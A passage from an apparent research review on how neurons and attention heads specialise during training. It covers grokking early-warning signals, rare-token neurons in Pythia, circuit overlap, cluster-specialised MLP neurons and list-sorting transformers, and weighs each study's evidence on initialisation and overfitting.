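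All three act on finished networks, so they show which part of the weights produces the right answers, but not whether purer neurons during training would lead to earlier or better generalisation. The gradient rescaling of Sager and colleagues raised purity during training, but it also changed how many neurons the network used, so it can't isolate the effect of purity. In the transformers of Yip and colleagues, a second wave at twice the main frequency was useful, so pushing every neuron towards a share of 1 could do harm.

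### Whether purity predicts test error before it moves

If purity rose only in networks that were going to generalise, it could serve as an early warning that needs no test data. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* tested this directly. For each run, it recorded the average of a signal over the first 5,000 steps and raised an alarm when the signal later exceeded this average by three standard deviations. The two-layer networks that never generalised had been trained on randomly shuffled answers, so they had no rule to learn:

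| Network | Signal | Alarm before generalisation | Alarm in runs that never generalised | Median lead, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer | IPR of input weights | 15 of 15 | 5 of 5 | 7,500 |
| Two-layer | Size of the gradient | 15 of 15 | 0 of 5 | 2,500 |
| Transformer | IPR of the embedding | 14 of 14 | 7 of 7 | 5,250 |

The IPR always rose before test accuracy reached 95%, but it also rose in every run that failed. In the two-layer networks, the alarm came as soon as the 5,000-step baseline ended, and it came later when the study used a longer baseline and earlier with a shorter one. The lead of 7,500 steps therefore mostly reflects when the measurement began.

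The failed transformers are limited evidence that IPR can rise without generalisation, because some might have generalised with more training. Their training stopped at 25,000 steps with test accuracies between 2% and 13%, most of them above the 1% expected from guessing, and weaker weight decay usually delays grokking. The networks with shuffled answers rule out this explanation for the two-layer case, since their IPR rose although there was nothing to generalise.

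Still, the test only detects the first clear departure from the baseline, and a departure of three standard deviations can be small in absolute terms. The test therefore does not distinguish a network whose IPR has barely begun to rise from one whose neurons have almost reached the IPR of a single wave, although the second may be much more likely to have learned the rule.

Restricted loss tracks the rule more specifically, but it doesn't forecast the transition either. Calculating it requires the key frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues took from the finished network, and they say they have no general way to predict when the transition will come. In the two-layer networks, only one of 63 combinations of signal, baseline and threshold gave early warnings without false alarms. It used the gradient's size as the signal, and the study treats it as exploratory. With a baseline of 2,500 steps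 instead of 5,000, it raised an alarm in all five networks trained on shuffled answers.

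## Evidence from language models and other small networks

In this section, "frequency" means how often a token (a word or part of a word) occurs in text, not the frequency of a wave. Language has no known counterpart to the Fourier basis, so researchers can't calculate a top-frequency share for a language model's neurons. They define specialisation in other ways, such as by a neuron's effect on particular tokens, so any comparison with modular addition is loose.

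### Neurons with a large effect on rare tokens

Liu, Wang and Li (2025), in *Emergent Specialization*, looked for specialised neurons in the last MLP layer of Pythia, a family of language models with public training data and checkpoints (copies of the weights from different points in training). They measured each neuron's influence by mean ablation:

1. Run the model on some text and record the neuron's activation n.
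2. Replace n with n̄, the neuron's average activation over a reference dataset. This changes the model's final list of internal values from x to x + (n̄ − n)·w, where w is the neuron's list of output weights.
3. Record how much the loss changes in either direction, and average this over many tokens.

The team sampled 25,088 tokens of web text and kept only correctly spelled English words in the lower half of the frequency distribution. They then ranked the neurons by influence and compared the ranking with a power law, which is a straight line on logarithmic scales:

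log(influence) ≈ β − κ · log(rank)

In the Pythia model with 410 million parameters, about 11% of the neurons followed this line, and 87.4% had much less influence than it predicts. The top 1.7%, or about 70 of 4,096 neurons, had more influence than the line predicts. Liu and colleagues call this group the plateau.

Early in training there was no plateau, and the top-ranked neurons lay on the line. Their extra influence grew gradually over later checkpoints. The paper describes this as development from a homogeneous initial state, which suggests that training creates the specialised neurons.

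However, it is weak evidence against a role for the initial weights. An untrained language model gives every token a similar probability whatever a single neuron does, so no neuron can have much influence yet, even if its weights already make it a likely specialist. The curves also follow ranks, not individual neurons, so the top neurons at one checkpoint may not be the top neurons at the next. The study helps explain why some neurons become specialists, but it didn't test whether the initial weights predict which neurons join the plateau.

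Liu, Wang and Li (2025), in *Distributed Specialization*, extended the work to GPT-2 and to Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. They discarded the rarest tokens, whose results were erratic, and defined rare tokens as those below the 15th percentile of frequency among the rest. About 1% of neurons formed a plateau for rare tokens, while common tokens had no plateau. The plateau is therefore not just a side effect of ranking neurons. But the comparison covers only the shapes of the two curves, so a neuron on the rare-token plateau could still have a considerable effect on common tokens.

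The evidence on whether these neurons form a separate module is mixed. *Distributed Specialization* scored how clearly neurons divide into groups with related activations. Plateau neurons scored 0.27 to 0.39, and random neurons scored 0.15 to 0.19. Plateau neurons scored higher in all five models, but the difference was significant in only one, so the paper concludes that they are not clustered. *No Clustering, No Routing* (Liu, 2025) used a different version of the score and found no significant difference in two models.

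A conference abstract also titled *Distributed Specialization* interprets the gradual emergence of plateau neurons as a sign that their specialisation was not "pre-defined". Liu is more cautious and says the findings are correlational and don't establish how the neurons develop during training.

None of these studies measured overfitting. They didn't compare the loss on training text with the loss on unseen text, so they can't show whether rare-token neurons store memorised phrases or contribute to more general predictions.

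### Overlap between neurons before training

Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman (2024), in *Modularity in Transformers*, compared trained models with randomly initialised ones directly. They used an image classifier (ViT) and a language model (Mistral 7B). For each category of images or text, they selected the MLP neurons whose average activation on that category stood out most from a broad reference dataset. They then calculated the overlap between categories. If N_i is the set of neurons for category i, its overlap with category j is

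|N_i ∩ N_j| / |N_i|

In ViT, each category had about 12.5% of the neurons, so two unrelated random selections would also overlap by about 12.5%.

Pairs of categories that overlapped heavily in the trained model tended to overlap heavily in the random model too. Training changed the sizes of the overlaps considerably. Most extreme overlaps shrank, especially between dissimilar categories, while some similar categories, such as the two groups of vehicles in ViT, overlapped more. Pochinkov and colleagues conclude that some of the structure may be present at initialisation, which they see as evidence for a weak form of the lottery ticket hypothesis.

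A simpler explanation, which the study didn't test, is that similar inputs tend to produce similar activations even in a random network. Two sets of medical abstracts share many words, so they will activate many of the same random neurons. If this explanation is right, the pattern comes from the data, and almost any random weights would reproduce it.

The random model was also a new network from a single seed, not the starting point of the trained one, so neuron 500 in one has no connection to neuron 500 in the other. A lottery ticket depends on particular initial weights, and this comparison can't show that any of them survived training. Researchers could separate the explanations by repeating the comparison with many random networks and following individual neurons in a model whose initial weights are available.

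The study does contain evidence that training adds structure. The researchers grouped each layer's neurons by the similarity of their input weights. Neurons for the same category were more concentrated in a few of these groups in the trained models than in the random ones, particularly in the early layers of ViT and in the early and late layers of Mistral. The study didn't measure overfitting.

### Circuits that look specialised but work the same

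A difference in structure doesn't always mean a difference in function. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested this with circuits in five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. In this study, a circuit is a set of connections between attention heads and MLP layers that is enough to perform a task. The task was copying, in which the model should answer D after a prompt of the form A B C D … A B C.

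The team divided tokens into four bands by their frequency in Pythia's training data and added a control condition with tokens from all four. The rule stayed the same, and only token frequency changed. To extract a circuit, the ACDC algorithm goes through the model's connections and replaces the signal on each with the signal from a corrupted prompt. If this hardly changes the output, ACDC deletes the connection. Three extractions for each model and condition produced 75 circuits.

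The circuits looked structurally specialised. Two circuits from the same band shared more connections than two from different bands, and the difference was statistically reliable in every model. In the four larger models, circuits for rarer tokens were also larger. In the largest model, only 15% of the connections found appeared in every condition.

The functional tests gave a different result. Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the connections common to all five conditions and added those found in only one. If these extra connections were specialised, they should mainly improve accuracy on their own condition. In the largest model, they raised accuracy by 0.756 on their own condition and by 0.733 on the others, so 97% of the benefit transferred. Across the five models, the share that transferred ranged from 81% to 97%.

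The team also replaced a model's internal state at the final position with the state from a different prompt. In the four larger models, the answer then matched the other prompt's target at least 94% of the time, and this rate was almost the same whether or not the two prompts came from the same band. The team calls this mismatch between structure and function "phantom specialization".

A finding of no difference is convincing only if the test could have detected one, so the team trained small transformers on a task with two rules. The first token determined whether the model had to copy an answer from the prompt or recall one from a fixed table. In six models, separate ablations confirmed that the two rules used different parts of the network. In the table below, overlap is the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in at least one.

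| Networks | Overlap, same condition | Overlap, different conditions | Benefit that transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 70 million parameters | 0.795 | 0.763 | 81% |
| Pythia, 1.4 billion parameters | 0.385 | 0.366 | 97% |
| Small transformers with two rules | 0.789 | 0.211 | −6% |

The second row shows why a structural score needs a baseline. The overlap between frequency bands is 0.366, but repeating the extraction within a band gives only 0.385, so the low overlap between bands is little evidence that their mechanisms differ. When several connections can perform the same function, small differences between prompts can determine which ones ACDC keeps.

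The same caution applies to Fourier scores. Nanda and colleagues trained transformers from different seeds and found that they used the same algorithm with different key frequencies, so comparing only their spectra would exaggerate how much they differ. A high top-frequency share also doesn't establish what a neuron contributes. Establishing that requires an intervention, such as deleting neurons, as Doshi and colleagues did.

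The result is compatible with the studies of rare-token neurons, because ACDC treats each MLP layer as a single unit and would miss specialised neurons inside one. Bayat Makou and colleagues did find that the models settled on their final prediction later for rare tokens, about 78% to 90% of the way through their layers, compared with 61% to 72% for common ones. In a smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement, circuits again transferred well between frequency bands, but the circuits for rarer words were not consistently larger. The study tested its circuits on held-out prompts but didn't measure whether the Pythia models themselves had overfitted.

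### Neurons that specialise in one cluster

The closest parallel to single-frequency neurons comes from ordinary MLPs trained on clustered data. In *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026) built a dataset with 25 clusters and 60 input numbers per example. The first 25 numbers indicate the cluster, and the next 25 contain the information needed for the answer. In cluster 3, for example, the answer depends only on the third number in the second group. The last ten numbers are irrelevant. The network has to learn all this without separate cluster labels.

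A specialised neuron has nearly all its input weight on the two directions that matter for one cluster. If w is the neuron's list of input weights, μ_c the direction that identifies cluster c, and v_c the direction that determines its answer, the score is

S = max_c √(⟨w, μ_c⟩² + ⟨w, v_c⟩²) / ‖w‖

where ⟨ , ⟩ multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The score is 1 for a perfectly specialised neuron, and the threshold is 0.9. Like a top-frequency share, it requires researchers to know the relevant directions in advance. They know them here because they built the data.

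Between 16% and 78% of the active neurons passed the threshold, depending on the activation function. To find out how many would pass by chance, the team randomised the direction of each trained neuron's weights on the first 25 inputs and, separately, on the next 25, keeping the total weight on each group the same. The ten irrelevant weights were also unchanged, which matters because training could raise the score just by shrinking them, without favouring any cluster. Over 5,000 repetitions for each trained network, the average share of neurons that passed was below 0.00003% in every experiment, including those with less regular clusters.

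This control has the same purpose as the random baseline for Fourier scores, but it doesn't measure the untrained network. The initial weights are independent Gaussian numbers, so we can directly calculate the chance that an untrained neuron passes. That chance is below 10⁻¹⁹, which means the specialisation comes from training.

The initial weights can still determine which cluster a neuron specialises in. Abedsoltan and colleagues prove this for a two-layer ReLU network with a simpler dataset, very small initial weights and unlimited training data. As in the small-weight equations of He and colleagues, the neurons at first develop independently. Each one turns towards a direction in which its activation correlates more strongly with the answer, either positively or negatively. By direct calculation, cluster c adds a term to this correlation proportional to

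a_c · b_c³ · e^(−a_c²/2)

where a_c and b_c are the components of the neuron's direction along μ_c and v_c, with the direction scaled to length 1. A neuron split evenly between two clusters achieves only about half the correlation of a neuron devoted to one. The theorem says that such mixtures are unstable, and that almost every random starting direction leads to a single cluster. All clusters are equally likely, so with 25 clusters, 196 neurons are enough to cover every cluster with a probability of at least 99%.

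Training and the initial weights therefore have the same roles as in the lottery theorem for modular addition. Unlike that theorem, this one applies to ReLU neurons, but it concerns a different task and covers only the early part of training.

The experiments measure both training and test error, and therefore overfitting. Two of the activation functions, ReGLU and SwiGLU, multiply two weighted sums of the inputs. The number of specialised neurons in the table is calculated from the published averages.

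| Activation | Active neurons | Share specialised | Number specialised | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,879 | 15.7% | 609 | 0.0040 | 0.0544 |
| GELU | 431 | 77.7% | 335 | 0.0064 | 0.0235 |
| ReGLU | 406 | 44.3% | 180 | 0.0014 | 0.0119 |
| SwiGLU | 249 | 57.7% | 144 | 0.0027 | 0.0051 |

All four networks had a higher error on unseen examples than on training examples, by a factor of about 2 to 14. They still predicted the unseen examples well, since their errors were small compared with the variance of the answers, which is about 0.8. Whether specialisation seems to go with overfitting depends on whether one looks at the share of specialised neurons or their total number. The ReLU network has the smallest share and the largest gap between training and test error, which suggests that specialisation goes with less overfitting. But it also has the most specialised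 neurons in total, and test error rises with that number across all four networks. The activation functions differ in other ways too, so the table isn't enough to settle the question.

Neurons with specialised weights didn't always have specialised activity either. GELU had the largest share of neurons above the threshold, but fewer than half of these had most of their activation energy on their own cluster, compared with about 96% for ReGLU.

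### Attention heads in small transformers

Attention heads can also specialise, and two simple tasks show how much this depends on the training data. In the first task, small transformers without MLPs continued sequences in which a random block of six letters repeats four times. They developed mechanisms that would be of little use in ordinary language. One suppresses the current letter as a prediction for the next, which helps because a random letter follows itself only once in 26 times. Some heads also suppress other recent letters.

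These mechanisms work less well on sequences with doubled letters, such as AABBCC repeated, where the loss rose from 1.40 to 2.31 in a two-layer model and from 1.24 to 2.31 in a one-layer model with modified attention. Such sequences could occur in training but were rare, so the higher loss is not by itself a sign of overfitting. The experiment provides no evidence about overfitting, because it didn't compare the loss on sequences seen in training, which were less than 1% of the roughly 309 million possible, with the loss on the rest.

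For the second task, Urdshals and Urdshals (2025), in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, trained one-layer transformers with two attention heads and no MLP to sort lists of ten different numbers between 0 and 50. At first, both heads copied numbers from overlapping ranges. Later, each head took over its own ranges, and the loss fell further. This split also developed without weight decay, as did the single-frequency neurons in the full-data experiments of He and colleagues.

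The kind of specialisation depended on the gaps between neighbouring numbers in the sorted lists. With an average gap of about 4.7, the heads divided the numbers between them. When the researchers removed widely spaced lists until the average was about 2.2, the heads did the same at first, but one gradually switched to counteracting the other's copying. Swapping the two heads leaves the network's answers unchanged, so the data can't determine which head takes which role. Something else must, and the random initial weights are an obvious candidate.

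Urdshals and Urdshals checked for overfitting. They confirmed that no list appeared in both the training and validation sets, and found no difference between the two losses. At least in these transformers, then, the heads specialised without overfitting. While the heads were dividing the numbers among themselves, the loss fell on lists like those in the training data, but not on lists with more closely spaced numbers.
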